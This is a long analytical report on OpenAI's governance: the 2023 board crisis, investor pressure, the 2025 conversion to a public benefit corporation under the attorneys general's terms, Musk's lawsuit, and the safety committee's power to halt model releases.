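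### What investors could do without votes

Microsoft's most effective pressure came through OpenAI's staff. An employee who threatens to resign normally risks a period without work, and a workforce risks being scattered among competitors. Microsoft's offer to hire them removed most of that risk, because employees could threaten to leave together knowing where they would go if the directors refused their demands.

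Employees also had money at stake. The press widely reported that investors led by Thrive Capital had been about to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The dismissal put the sale in doubt. Thrive was free not to buy, so it didn't need a vote to make the directors' decision cost employees money.

But some employees signed for other reasons. Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher at OpenAI, testified in 2026 that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. She explains in *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* that Altman's return seemed the best way to stop OpenAI from disintegrating. Her testimony complicates the Harvard Law Review chapter's suggestion that employees acted to protect their stock. It also shows that Microsoft's offer gave even an employee who worried about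 safety a reason to sign.

Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power, but cutting it off would have hurt both companies. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that Microsoft had taken "a massive dependency on OpenAI" and had diverted scarce computing power from its own AI teams. Hiring OpenAI's staff was a better threat because Microsoft had secured access to the intellectual property the partnership produced, so with the researchers as well, it would have had much of what it was paying OpenAI for.

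The need for future funding was the slowest source of pressure. OpenAI still needed far more money than it had, and few investors would fund a company whose staff had left. Customers applied less pressure. In his message to staff on returning, Altman wrote that OpenAI had not lost a single customer, though they had only had a few days to switch.

Accounts differ on whether Microsoft demanded Altman's return. McCauley testified that Nadella seemed interested in restoring the old leadership, while Nadella denied demanding it, according to People Matters. In testimony reported by Courthouse News, Nadella said he had wanted to reassure Microsoft's customers, to hire Altman and Brockman, and to keep them from founding a competitor or joining Google or xAI. He could have had those aims without caring who ran OpenAI, but the offer to hire the two men would have weakened the directors either way.

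In Manne's theory of takeovers, a bidder must buy control of a company to change its management, but control of OpenAI was not for sale. Microsoft could instead offer jobs to nearly all of OpenAI's staff, leaving the nonprofit in control of a company with almost no employees. This would have been cheaper than a takeover because Microsoft would not have had to pay stockholders a premium. The directors had the legal right to refuse and let the staff leave, but they would have lost most of what they controlled, even though they kept their board seats.

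### Whether the dismissal was about safety

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and a special committee of the board published a summary of the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between the old directors and Altman. It found that the decision was not driven by concerns about safety or security, the speed of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors and customers. It also found that the old directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

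WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, so its findings deserve weight. But they reached the public through people with an interest in the outcome. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back. OpenAI did not publish the report itself (OODA Loop, 2024), so outsiders cannot check whether the summary is fair to the old directors. WilmerHale did conclude that the old directors' public statement had described their reasons accurately, and Taylor told reporters that they had acted in good faith.

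More evidence came out in April and May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. Sutskever testified that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year and that, at the request of board members, he had compiled a 52-page document with evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying". He said Altman's conduct, which included setting executives against each other, was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI. In recorded testimony described in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), Murati complained of Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person".

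McCauley listed resistance to oversight among the board's concerns. She also said Altman had wrongly claimed that OpenAI's lawyers told him a model called GPT-4 Turbo could launch in India without going through an internal safety board. Altman rejected the accusations. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he testified, according to California Insider. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with Altman and OpenAI against Musk, who said he would appeal. But the jury was deciding Musk's claims about the charity and did not have to decide whether the board was right to fire Altman.

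The testimony and WilmerHale's finding conflict less than they seem to. The directors claimed that they could not rely on what Altman told them. None of them seems to have claimed that OpenAI was about to release a dangerous model, and they did not dismiss him to stop a release. Obtaining information is the first of the four powers of safety oversight, and the others are hard to use without it. For example, a board cannot decide sensibly whether to delay a model's release if it can't find out whether the model needed a safety review. Schizer argued similarly for Musk's side that a board should not accept a chief executive who skips a review and misleads others about it, even if the model turns out to be harmless.

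Others blame the directors for handling the dismissal badly. WilmerHale found that the directors acted in a hurry, without warning important partners, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond, and that they did not expect to destabilize the company. Nadella called it "amateur city" and said he could not get clear answers about the reasons. A summary of the journalist Keach Hagey's account, *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, stresses that the board failed to persuade executives and employees.

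The directors had material that might have persuaded some of the staff. Sutskever's document was long, and according to Toner, Murati had also supplied evidence. But Murati supported the board's initial decision only in private, while discussing Altman's possible return with him. In texts from that weekend quoted by Fortune (2026), he asked her whether things were "directionally good or bad", and she replied, "Sam this is very bad." If she had defended the dismissal publicly, the staff might have hesitated.

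A good explanation probably would not have been enough. Campbell signed because she was afraid of where everyone would go, and she would have been just as afraid if the directors had published all 52 pages. The planned share sale and Microsoft's offer would not have changed either. Better preparation might have won the directors more time, or a compromise in which some of them stayed. To keep Altman out, they would probably also have needed a successor most of the staff would follow, and they never found one.

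The dismissal therefore counts as a failure of safety oversight in a limited sense. The directors lawfully used their strongest power to remove a chief executive they thought was keeping information from them, and three of them lost their seats as a result. This is weak evidence about what would happen if a board tried to stop a particular model and could show staff why it was dangerous. Researchers who had run the tests themselves might take the board's side. But investors would have the same reasons and means to object.

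Defeating OpenAI's board did not require amending the company's certificate of incorporation. The nonprofit controlled the company on November 22 exactly as it had on November 16, but with different people on its board. Investors in Danone likewise removed Faber without changing its legal mission.

### The new board and the first safety committee

Microsoft got a seat on the board as a non-voting observer, which let it follow the board's discussions. It gave up the seat in July 2024, when competition regulators were examining its partnership with OpenAI.

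In March 2024, on the day it published WilmerHale's findings, the board reappointed Altman as a director and added three others: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who had run the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of the delivery company Instacart. It also tightened its conflict-of-interest policy, opened an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers and created a committee on mission and strategy. The old board's main complaint was that managers had kept information from it, and the hotline could bring such information to directors. But Campbell testified that she was concerned the new members lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced.

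Two of OpenAI's senior safety researchers, Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May. Leike accused the company of neglecting its "safety culture and processes" in favor of "shiny products", Fortune (2024) reported. On May 28, soon after OpenAI began training its next major model, the board formed its first Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

This committee could only make recommendations to the full board. OpenAI named four directors to it: Taylor as chair, D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman (OpenAI, 2024). Five employees joined them, including the heads of security, alignment science and the team that assesses dangerous capabilities. Altman and people who worked for him therefore held six of the nine seats, so the first SSC barely qualified as safety oversight.

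It had 90 days to review OpenAI's safeguards. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined the board in June, and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, followed in August. Kolter researches AI safety, so his appointment answered part of Campbell's objection.

In September the board changed the committee's membership and powers, as the committee had recommended. Kolter became chair, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the other members. Altman, Taylor and the five employees left the committee. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that managers would brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major models. The committee would also approve a new safety framework and, "along with the full board", could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

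The full board had always been able to delay a release, because it controlled the company. In September, OpenAI assigned a small group of directors, none of them employees, to consider whether to delay releases. This was an improvement on the spring, when the chief executive sat on the committee that reviewed his own decisions. But the phrase "along with the full board" left unclear whether the committee could stop a model by itself if the other directors disagreed. OpenAI's later commitments to two attorneys general would address that question.

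The committee also depended on managers for much of its information. It was to receive regular reports and meet members of the safety teams, but OpenAI did not announce any right for the committee to commission its own tests. By the end of 2024, OpenAI had also eliminated both of the teams studying long-term risks that Campbell described. One worked on keeping AI aligned with human values, and the other, her own, worked on preparing for superhuman AI. About half of her team left the company.

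The board announced the committee's new powers in a blog post. It did not need anyone else's consent to grant them or, under the terms published that September, to withdraw them.

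## OpenAI's conversion to a public benefit corporation, 2024–2025

In September 2024, OpenAI put outside directors in charge of its safety committee. That same month, the press reported that the company wanted to end the nonprofit's control of the business. The committee belonged to the nonprofit's board, so it might soon have lost its new power to delay a model's release. Over the next thirteen months, OpenAI announced one plan, replaced it with another, and then completed a third version with conditions that two attorneys general had negotiated.

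| Version | Who chooses the directors of the business | Profit cap | Safety power outside management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old structure | The nonprofit runs the business itself | Excess returns go to the nonprofit | The nonprofit's board can stop any model |
| December 2024 plan | Stockholders, with the nonprofit as a minority holder | Not mentioned | None for the nonprofit |
| May 2025 plan | The nonprofit | Abolished | Choosing the directors, with no published rule on safety |
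| October 2025 outcome | The nonprofit, though stockholders can also remove some | Abolished | A nonprofit committee can halt releases, and directors must ignore stockholders' returns on safety questions |

### The investors' deadlines

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors who valued it at $157 billion. According to press reports, the investment would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a conventional for-profit company and lifted the cap on the investors' returns within two years. According to other accounts, the investors could take their money back or renegotiate the price if OpenAI missed the deadline.

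SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, set a tighter deadline. At the end of March 2025, it agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI at a valuation of $300 billion, with co-investors supplying $10 billion of the total. OpenAI would receive $10 billion in April and the remaining $30 billion later, but SoftBank could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by December 31, 2025.

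According to the theory of investor discipline, founders who need capital accept limits on their power because investors insist on them. OpenAI's investors instead insisted on removing a limit, the cap on their returns, which is unsurprising because the cap cost them money. There is no sign that they asked OpenAI to abolish the safety committee, but no investor seems to have made its investment conditional on keeping it either.

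### The December 2024 plan

On December 27, 2024, OpenAI announced that its business would become a Delaware PBC with ordinary stock. It said that investors at this scale needed conventional equity and fewer special arrangements. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business" (quoted in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring*, 2025), and the nonprofit would hire its own staff for charitable work in health care, education and science.

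Stockholders would have elected the PBC's directors, with the nonprofit voting as a minority holder. The directors would have had, at best, the usual PBC duty to balance the mission against returns, and OpenAI had not promised that the PBC would adopt the nonprofit's mission. The attorneys general would have lost nearly all their influence over the business, because they supervise charities and the charity would no longer have controlled any entity that made models.

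Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* based its objection on the purpose in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The group argued that building AGI is only one way to pursue that purpose, and in support it quoted OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that "the true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI." If that is right, the directors had to justify the plan by explaining how giving up control would make AGI go better for everybody else, not just how it would help the company raise money and build faster.

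### Musk's $97.4 billion offer

The plan also raised the question of whether the nonprofit would receive fair value, which charity directors must obtain when they give up a valuable asset. In January 2025, press reports valued the stake OpenAI was considering for the nonprofit at about $30 billion. Not For Private Gain calculates that this is between 9% and 19% of the company, depending on the valuation used.

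On February 10, a group led by Musk that included xAI and Valor Equity Partners offered $97.4 billion for all the nonprofit's assets. The board unanimously rejected the offer four days later.

Musk could not bypass the directors, because a nonprofit has no stockholders who could sell him their shares or vote the directors out, and its directors choose their own successors. Unlike Twitter's directors, who worked for stockholders, OpenAI's directors served a charitable purpose, so they could refuse any sum if they thought selling to Musk would harm that purpose.

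But the $97.4 billion offer gave the attorneys general a figure to compare with OpenAI's own valuation. Having just refused that much, the board would have found it awkward to tell them that $30 billion was fair. When OpenAI completed the restructuring in October, the nonprofit received stock worth about $130 billion, or 26% of a company valued at $500 billion.

Much of that increase came from the rising value of OpenAI. At the percentages implied by the January figure, the nonprofit's stake would have been worth between $44 billion and $96 billion by October. The remaining $34 billion to $86 billion came from the nonprofit getting a larger percentage. Musk's offer and the attorneys general probably both helped it get that larger percentage, though nobody can say how much each contributed. The Delaware Department of Justice had hired the investment bank Moelis to analyze the transaction.

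As a share of OpenAI's valuation, the nonprofit received less than Musk had offered. His $97.4 billion bid was 32.5% of the $300 billion valuation at which SoftBank invested seven weeks later, and the same share of $500 billion would have been about $162 billion. But Musk was also bidding for control, and in October the nonprofit kept the power to choose the directors.

The offer may also have helped preserve that power. Not For Private Gain cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off an unwanted takeover. Companies often use such rights to entrench founders. If the report was right, the takeover threat pushed OpenAI toward keeping a form of safety oversight, but only because the same voting rights would protect its current leaders from Musk. This is one press report about an option under discussion,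 and the attorneys general had their own reasons for wanting the nonprofit to keep control.

Musk had mixed motives as well. He offered to withdraw the bid if OpenAI's board dropped the conversion, which suggests he wanted leverage at least as much as the assets. He also owned a competitor. Evidence at the 2026 trial included texts in which he and Mark Zuckerberg discussed possibly trying to buy OpenAI together (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*).

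### The reversal in May 2025

On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The business would still become a PBC and remove its profit cap, but the nonprofit would choose the directors and become a large stockholder. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by the state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, and California's, Rob Bonta. Jennings had opened her review on October 9, 2024, more than two months before OpenAI published its first plan. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that lawyers for both states had argued that the public mission had to survive the restructuring.

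Ten days later OpenAI wrote to Bonta that the coalition petitioning him had "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. Some of the critics' complaints did concern a plan OpenAI had just abandoned.

Not For Private Gain replied that control over appointments was not enough. The old company's operating agreement put the mission above profit. A PBC's directors would have no duty to do the same unless the new certificate of incorporation imposed one, and OpenAI had not said that it would. A nonprofit could therefore pick every director and still have a board legally bound to weigh investors' returns when deciding whether to release a dangerous model.

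SoftBank stayed in the deal when the nonprofit kept control, and it paid the rest of its investment in December, after the conversion. Investors apparently cared more about uncapped stock than about who appointed the board. Their deadline may even have helped the states, because OpenAI needed both attorneys general not to challenge the conversion in court, and a review that continued past December 31 could have cost it $20 billion.

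### The terms of October 2025

OpenAI completed the conversion on October 28, 2025, a day after it signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Delaware issued its Statement of No Objection on the 28th, on largely the same terms. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC.

#### Appointing and removing directors

Under clause 2 of the California memorandum, the nonprofit has the "sole power and authority" to appoint the PBC's directors as long as it holds OpenAI's Class N stock. It also has power to remove them, but the clause does not describe that power as "sole". Delaware's summary makes the same distinction.

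Not For Private Gain found that under the PBC's certificate of incorporation, holders of two thirds of the stock can also remove directors, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The first board had seven members, so stockholders could dismiss two a year, and the nonprofit would choose the replacements.

The two-thirds vote needed for removal is hard to reach at present. If every common share carries one vote, then without the Foundation's 26%, about nine tenths of the remaining shares would have to vote for removal. The other shareholders could not reach two thirds without Microsoft, which owns 27%. However, the Foundation's percentage will fall if OpenAI issues more shares, and the power to remove directors may make them hesitate to delay a profitable product even if it is never used.

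The OpenAI Foundation holds a 26% stake in the PBC, but it appoints every director and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The nonprofit gave up its direct management of the business and most of its claim to the profits. Some press reports missed the difference between owning shares and choosing directors. The Week's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission* (2026), for example, concluded from the 26% stake that the nonprofit had given up nearly three quarters of its control.

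A greater weakness was that the two boards had almost the same members. Of the Foundation's eight directors in October 2025, all except Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, also sat on the PBC's board. The nonprofit's power to dismiss the PBC's directors was therefore held mostly by those same directors. The memorandum requires annual training for the shared directors on their separate duties. It also requires the nonprofit to have, within a year, a second director who does not sit on the PBC's board.

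OpenAI also changed who can dismiss the chief executive, if Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) is right. This e-commerce newsletter summarizes an analysis by David Schizer, Musk's expert witness. A simple majority of the nonprofit's board used to be enough, but bylaws from October 2025 require two thirds of the PBC's nonemployee directors. The first board had six such directors, so the rule required four votes, the same as a simple majority. With eight, it would require six votes instead of five. A majority of the Foundation's board could still get around the rule by replacing PBC directors who refused to dismiss the chief executive.

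#### The mission-only rule

Clause 8 requires OpenAI's certificate of incorporation to provide that, on "safety and security issues", the PBC's board must consider only the mission and may not consider stockholders' financial interests. This stricter rule replaces a PBC's usual balancing duty on those issues. The clause relies on section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, which allows a certificate to depart from the default rules on how a board manages the company.

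This would bar the directors of the hypothetical $1 trillion company from counting the $15 billion that stockholders stood to gain from faster releases, and would require them to consider the harm to everyone else.

But a duty to the mission does not quite require directors to put safety first. Under the rule, a director could sincerely argue that people will benefit from getting a powerful model sooner, or that OpenAI has to stay ahead of less careful competitors. The rule also leaves "safety and security issues" largely undefined, and a board that classified a decision as commercial could go back to balancing. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering other conflicts between profit and mission, such as lobbying. OpenAI had still not published its interpretation of "safety and security issues" when Not For Private Gain (2026) returned to the subject in September.

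#### The power to halt a release

The SSC remains a committee of the nonprofit. Under clause 11 it can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. OpenAI's 2024 announcement had given the committee this power "along with the full board". Clause 11 omits that phrase, so on a plain reading the SSC can halt a release by itself.

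The details are in two documents that OpenAI has not published: a written consent of the nonprofit's board from September 15, 2024, and a contract that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the PBC's safety and security decisions. As the SSC's chair, Kolter may attend all meetings of the PBC's board and its committees, and the PBC must give him everything its directors receive. The PBC must also give the nonprofit reasonable access to staff, research and models without charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.

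The committee's authority is easier to reduce than the mission-only rule, because that authority comes from the nonprofit's board and a contract with a company whose directors the nonprofit chooses. Stockholders have no vote on it. The nonprofit must tell California's attorney general before making a material change to the committee's authority, but it only has to provide the text of a material contract amendment "promptly". Clause 11 also provides that the committee "will continue to have" the power to halt releases, so abolishing the committee would probably breach the memorandum.

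#### What OpenAI must tell the attorneys general

Clause 19 requires 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control of the PBC, a change to its mission, an amendment that removes the nonprofit's sole right to appoint directors or materially reduces the rights of OpenAI's Class N stock, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The 21 days do not begin until the notice is complete. The attorney general may hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to assess the proposal.

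This notice does not come with a veto, but 21 days is long enough to prepare a lawsuit. By contrast, xAI had dropped its benefit status more than a year before outsiders learned of it. OpenAI's senior managers must also be available to meet California's office every quarter. The PBC must report publicly on its mission every year, whereas Delaware's statute requires only a report to stockholders every two years.

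The Delaware Department of Justice says its notice term covers "significant changes in corporate governance", which sounds broader than California's. Not For Private Gain, which had the full statement, treats the two terms as equivalent.

### Who could repeal the mission-only rule

The PBC's board has to propose the amendment, holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock (or more, if the certificate requires it) have to approve it, and the nonprofit has to agree in writing beforehand.

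The nonprofit gives or withholds its consent through the Class N veto, which covers changes to the mission-only rule. Clause 7 of the California Attorney General's memorandum lists the actions for which the PBC needs the nonprofit's approval, including amending "any provision of Article III (Public Benefit)" of the certificate. Clause 8 describes the mission-only rule without giving its place in the certificate, but Not For Private Gain cites the filed document and locates the rule in the second paragraph of Article III.

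The duty's location in the charter matters because the duty does not belong to any class of stock, so Delaware's statutory class vote would not have protected it. If the drafters had put the same sentence in an article on the board's powers, the PBC's board and a majority of the votes could have deleted it. The nonprofit would then have had to argue that the deletion damaged its rights as the holder of Class N.

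Clause 7 might leave room for dispute over whether a merger could change Article III without approval. The clause mentions changes "by way of merger or otherwise" only where it protects the rights of Class N, not where it protects Article III. It separately requires approval for a "Deemed Liquidation Event" or a sale of material assets, but a merger with an empty shell that leaves the company with the same owners may not count as either. The memorandum leaves the details to other documents, and the certificate may close this gap. The PBC's board would also have to approve the merger first, and the nonprofit could replace the board.

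The nonprofit can also give up its veto. Clause 2 lets the nonprofit's board surrender the Class N stock, and every approval right in clause 7 lasts only while the nonprofit holds that stock. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that these rights would survive a stock market listing.

The Class N veto protects the rule against outsiders much better than against the directors themselves. Investors formally cannot repeal the rule, however many shares they own. But in October 2025, seven of the nonprofit's eight directors also sat on the corporation's board, so nearly the same people would propose a repeal and approve it for the nonprofit. They would also need the consent of stockholders, who would gain financially if directors could consider returns again.

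If the directors agreed to repeal the mission-only rule, the attorneys general might be the only people left to object, and they might not hear of it in advance, because the rule is not on the list of changes that require 21 days' notice. OpenAI could argue that repeal doesn't change the mission, since the PBC would have the same purpose and would only be allowed to weigh other things against it. California could answer that it relied on the rule when it agreed not to object to the conversion, and that neither side can end the memorandum alone. It could also sue the nonprofit's directors for breaching their duty to the charity. A claim under the memorandum would have to start with the nonprofit, because the nonprofit is the other party to it and the PBC is not.

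### What each side made of the outcome

In place of the cap, the nonprofit got its 26% stake and a warrant, a right to receive more shares if OpenAI's stock rises at least tenfold within fifteen years. That would take growth of about 17% a year and value the company at roughly $5 trillion. OpenAI describes the additional equity as significant but has not disclosed the amount. It says the stake and the warrant together position the nonprofit to be the largest single long-term beneficiary of OpenAI's success.

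Not For Private Gain could not establish whether this was a good exchange for the nonprofit. Reports from 2023 put the nonprofit's direct stake in the old company at only about 2%, but it also had a claim to everything above the caps, which would have been worth far more than a 26% stake if OpenAI became as valuable as its founders once imagined. Outsiders cannot compare the old holdings with the new ones without knowing the individual caps and the terms of the warrant. The published values of the stakes are estimates because OpenAI's shares do not trade on a market (Claims Journal, 2026).

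The warrant also creates a conflict of interest, because the nonprofit is supposed to judge safety without regard to stockholders' returns but now receives a bonus if those returns are very large within a fixed time. The directors on the SSC would not personally receive the bonus, but a delay on safety grounds could still cost the charity they serve a lot of money.

The nonprofit also lost its claim to govern AGI. OpenAI had told the US Senate in 2023 that AGI was reserved for the nonprofit, and Microsoft's license excluded it. Microsoft's rights now extend to AGI, and the nonprofit has only the powers already described. It kept the OpenAI Charter, which promises that if a careful project comes close to AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and help it. A lawyer in Delaware's office called keeping the Charter one of the key concessions. But the PBC's certificate of incorporation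 does not include the promise, so Not For Private Gain does not regard it as legally binding on the company.

The group concluded that the restructuring was still contrary to the charitable mission but "a substantial improvement" on the December plan. It said that OpenAI had kept most of its ability to build AGI safely but lost some of the guardrails that stopped it from building AGI unsafely. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, written when the proposed stake was $100 billion, asked the attorneys general to reject the plan. It argued that OpenAI had been functioning as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023, whatever control the nonprofit had on paper. The events of that month support this description, but they also show that a formal power to choose directors gives less control than it appears to.

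Bonta said the concessions would ensure that charitable assets went to their intended purpose, and predicted that OpenAI would prioritize safety. OpenAI, which had originally wanted a quite different outcome, said the result came from nearly a year of constructive dialogue with both offices.

Investors seem to have been content, even though the nonprofit still held its veto and the SSC could still stop a release. In March 2026 they put in another $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, including $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The claim that OpenAI could raise money at this scale only with fewer special arrangements was therefore at most half right, because it needed to abolish the cap but not to end the nonprofit's control.

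### The missing word in the tax filings

American charities describe their mission every year in a public tax filing. Fortune (2026) counted six changes of wording in OpenAI's nine filings. In the first, for 2016, OpenAI described building safe AI as part of a larger community and sharing its plans openly, but it soon dropped the promise of openness. By 2022 the mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." In the filing for 2024, submitted in November 2025, OpenAI removed both "safely" and the phrase about financial return, and gave its mission only as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

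Fortune quotes Tufts University professor Alnoor Ebrahim as saying that the changes "explicitly signal" that OpenAI now puts profits ahead of safe products. The changes may well reflect its priorities, but the new wording is almost exactly the purpose already in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. Not For Private Gain had quoted that purpose against OpenAI before the filing. Delaware's attorney general still describes the mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of the technology.

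A tax filing is also not a governing document, so managers can reword it without a vote. The change did not reduce the SSC's powers or any director's duties. The mission-only rule in the PBC's certificate has far more legal effect than the deleted word, though it received much less attention. The filings still give outsiders a useful yearly record. Willison (2026) points out that Anthropic does not have to file them because it is a PBC, not a nonprofit.

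### Musk's lawsuit

Musk had sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024. He said they had "stolen a charity" to which he had given $38 million, and he accused Microsoft of helping them. He wanted the court to remove both men, unwind the restructuring and send the nonprofit more than $130 billion, according to Gold and Delouya, or $150 billion, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

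In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the conversion before trial, calling such an order "extraordinary and rarely granted". In the view of Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*, she was also very reluctant to undo the work of public officials once the attorneys general had negotiated their terms.

The trial lasted three weeks. On May 18, 2026, nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. California allows three years for a claim that someone has breached a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* gives the resulting cutoff dates for the three claims as August 2021, August 2022 and November 2021. Musk testified that he had trusted Altman's reassurances until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. OpenAI's lawyers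 replied that he had known about plans for a for-profit company since 2017 and had wanted to control one himself.

The jury was advisory, and the judge adopted its finding the same day. Because the claims were filed too late, the jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary, notes that the instructions on the verdict form were to skip that question. The outcome is therefore not an endorsement of the conversion, although it removed the most serious legal threat to it.

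OpenAI's defense relied partly on the nonprofit control it had tried to give up. Its lawyers told the court that a nonprofit board still ran the company and that the mission had not changed. Two law professors, Daniel Hemel and John Coates, testified that the for-profit business had created about $200 billion in value for the nonprofit. Under the December 2024 plan, OpenAI could have made only the financial argument.

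Musk said he would appeal, but he needs a final judgment first, and other claims are still open. On May 19 he asked the judge to enter a separate judgment on the charity claims. Mondaq reported after mid-August that she had not yet done so and that he had not appealed. The remaining claims concern competition, including whether OpenAI stopped its investors from funding rivals such as xAI. The judge has expressed doubts about these claims because competition in AI is so fierce, and in July she appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole case.

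## OpenAI's safety committee since the conversion

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) kept the power to halt a model's release after the October 2025 conversion. The best evidence that it has used this power comes from its chair, Zico Kolter, who testified in May 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. In the transcript that Not For Private Gain quoted in September 2026, he said the committee had formally requested a delay twice. He said it had also delayed models many other times by asking for information or more data before its final review, and that managers had not pushed back.

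Kolter was under oath, but he was describing his own committee at a trial where OpenAI's defense relied on the nonprofit being in control. In the quoted testimony, he does not name the models or give dates, reasons or the length of the delays. From September 2024, the committee had some power to delay releases, so one or both requests may have come before the conversion.

The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it asked only for delays they had little reason to refuse. Kolter spoke of requests, although OpenAI's memorandum with California lets the committee require a halt. The difference between requesting and requiring doesn't matter as long as managers grant every request, but the testimony includes no case in which the committee insisted on something managers wanted to refuse.

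### What the committee has to work with

In September 2024 the SSC consisted of Kolter, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, all part-time directors. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes how a release decision reaches them. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the model's risks and recommends safeguards. Altman, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release, and the SSC can intervene.

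The contract behind the committee's approval right is still unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether every release needs the committee's consent or goes ahead unless the committee objects. The difference matters because the members are part-time directors who may not have time to read the safety evaluations before a planned release. If their consent is required, they can delay the release by waiting, but otherwise the model is released unless they object.

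Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the OpenAI Foundation employed anyone to help with this work. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the conversion, for grantmaking and general operations. In September it still had no chief executive. Yet its holdings were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a tax filing covered in a New York Times report, which is quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). That figure includes $26.8 billion for rights to more shares, presumably the warrant the Foundation received in the conversion. Nearly all of this wealth is OpenAI stock, but the Foundation would not have to sell any to hire a few analysts, because the memorandum requires the company to provide, for free, the staff the Foundation reasonably needs.

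Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, told the court that AI research and safety are the company's job and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Safety research does have to happen where the models are, but the SSC's job is to check the company's work, and without its own analysts it has to rely largely on what managers tell it. Not For Private Gain objects that Taylor's description ignores the oversight OpenAI promised the attorneys general.

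The company has also lost people who could have informed the committee. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labor and philanthropic organizations, counts four safety teams that OpenAI dissolved over roughly two years. Its *OpenAI Report Card* says OpenAI dissolved the last of them, the Preparedness team, just before the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. OpenAI's head of safety systems announced that month that he was leaving.

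### Nine directors on both boards

By the summer of 2026 the Foundation had ten directors, and all except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The newest, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards in July. They run Nubank and BNY, financial companies that are OpenAI customers.

*Not For Private Gain* counts six of the ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. One is D'Angelo, whose company Quora is a major OpenAI customer. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, he also owns equity in the chip company Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum. Halting a model could therefore hurt businesses in which D'Angelo, a member of the original SSC, has a stake. The memorandum lets the company's board decide whether such ties compromise a director's independence.

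The memorandum also gave OpenAI a year to find a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board. On September 9, 2026, 48 days before the deadline, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked there from 2017 to 2021 and was advising the US government on technology. He also joined the SSC. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that Christiano attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. An observer is not a director, so this does not break the condition, and it lets another member of the committee hear what the company's directors discuss.

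EyesOnOpenAI calls Christiano's appointment the bare minimum and suspects it was a public relations move, because it came during an uproar over OpenAI's safety practices. The uproar may explain the timing, but Christiano was a strange choice if OpenAI only wanted good publicity. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" and wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He also said that he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices by joining, and that outsiders should judge developers by behavior and results they can verify.

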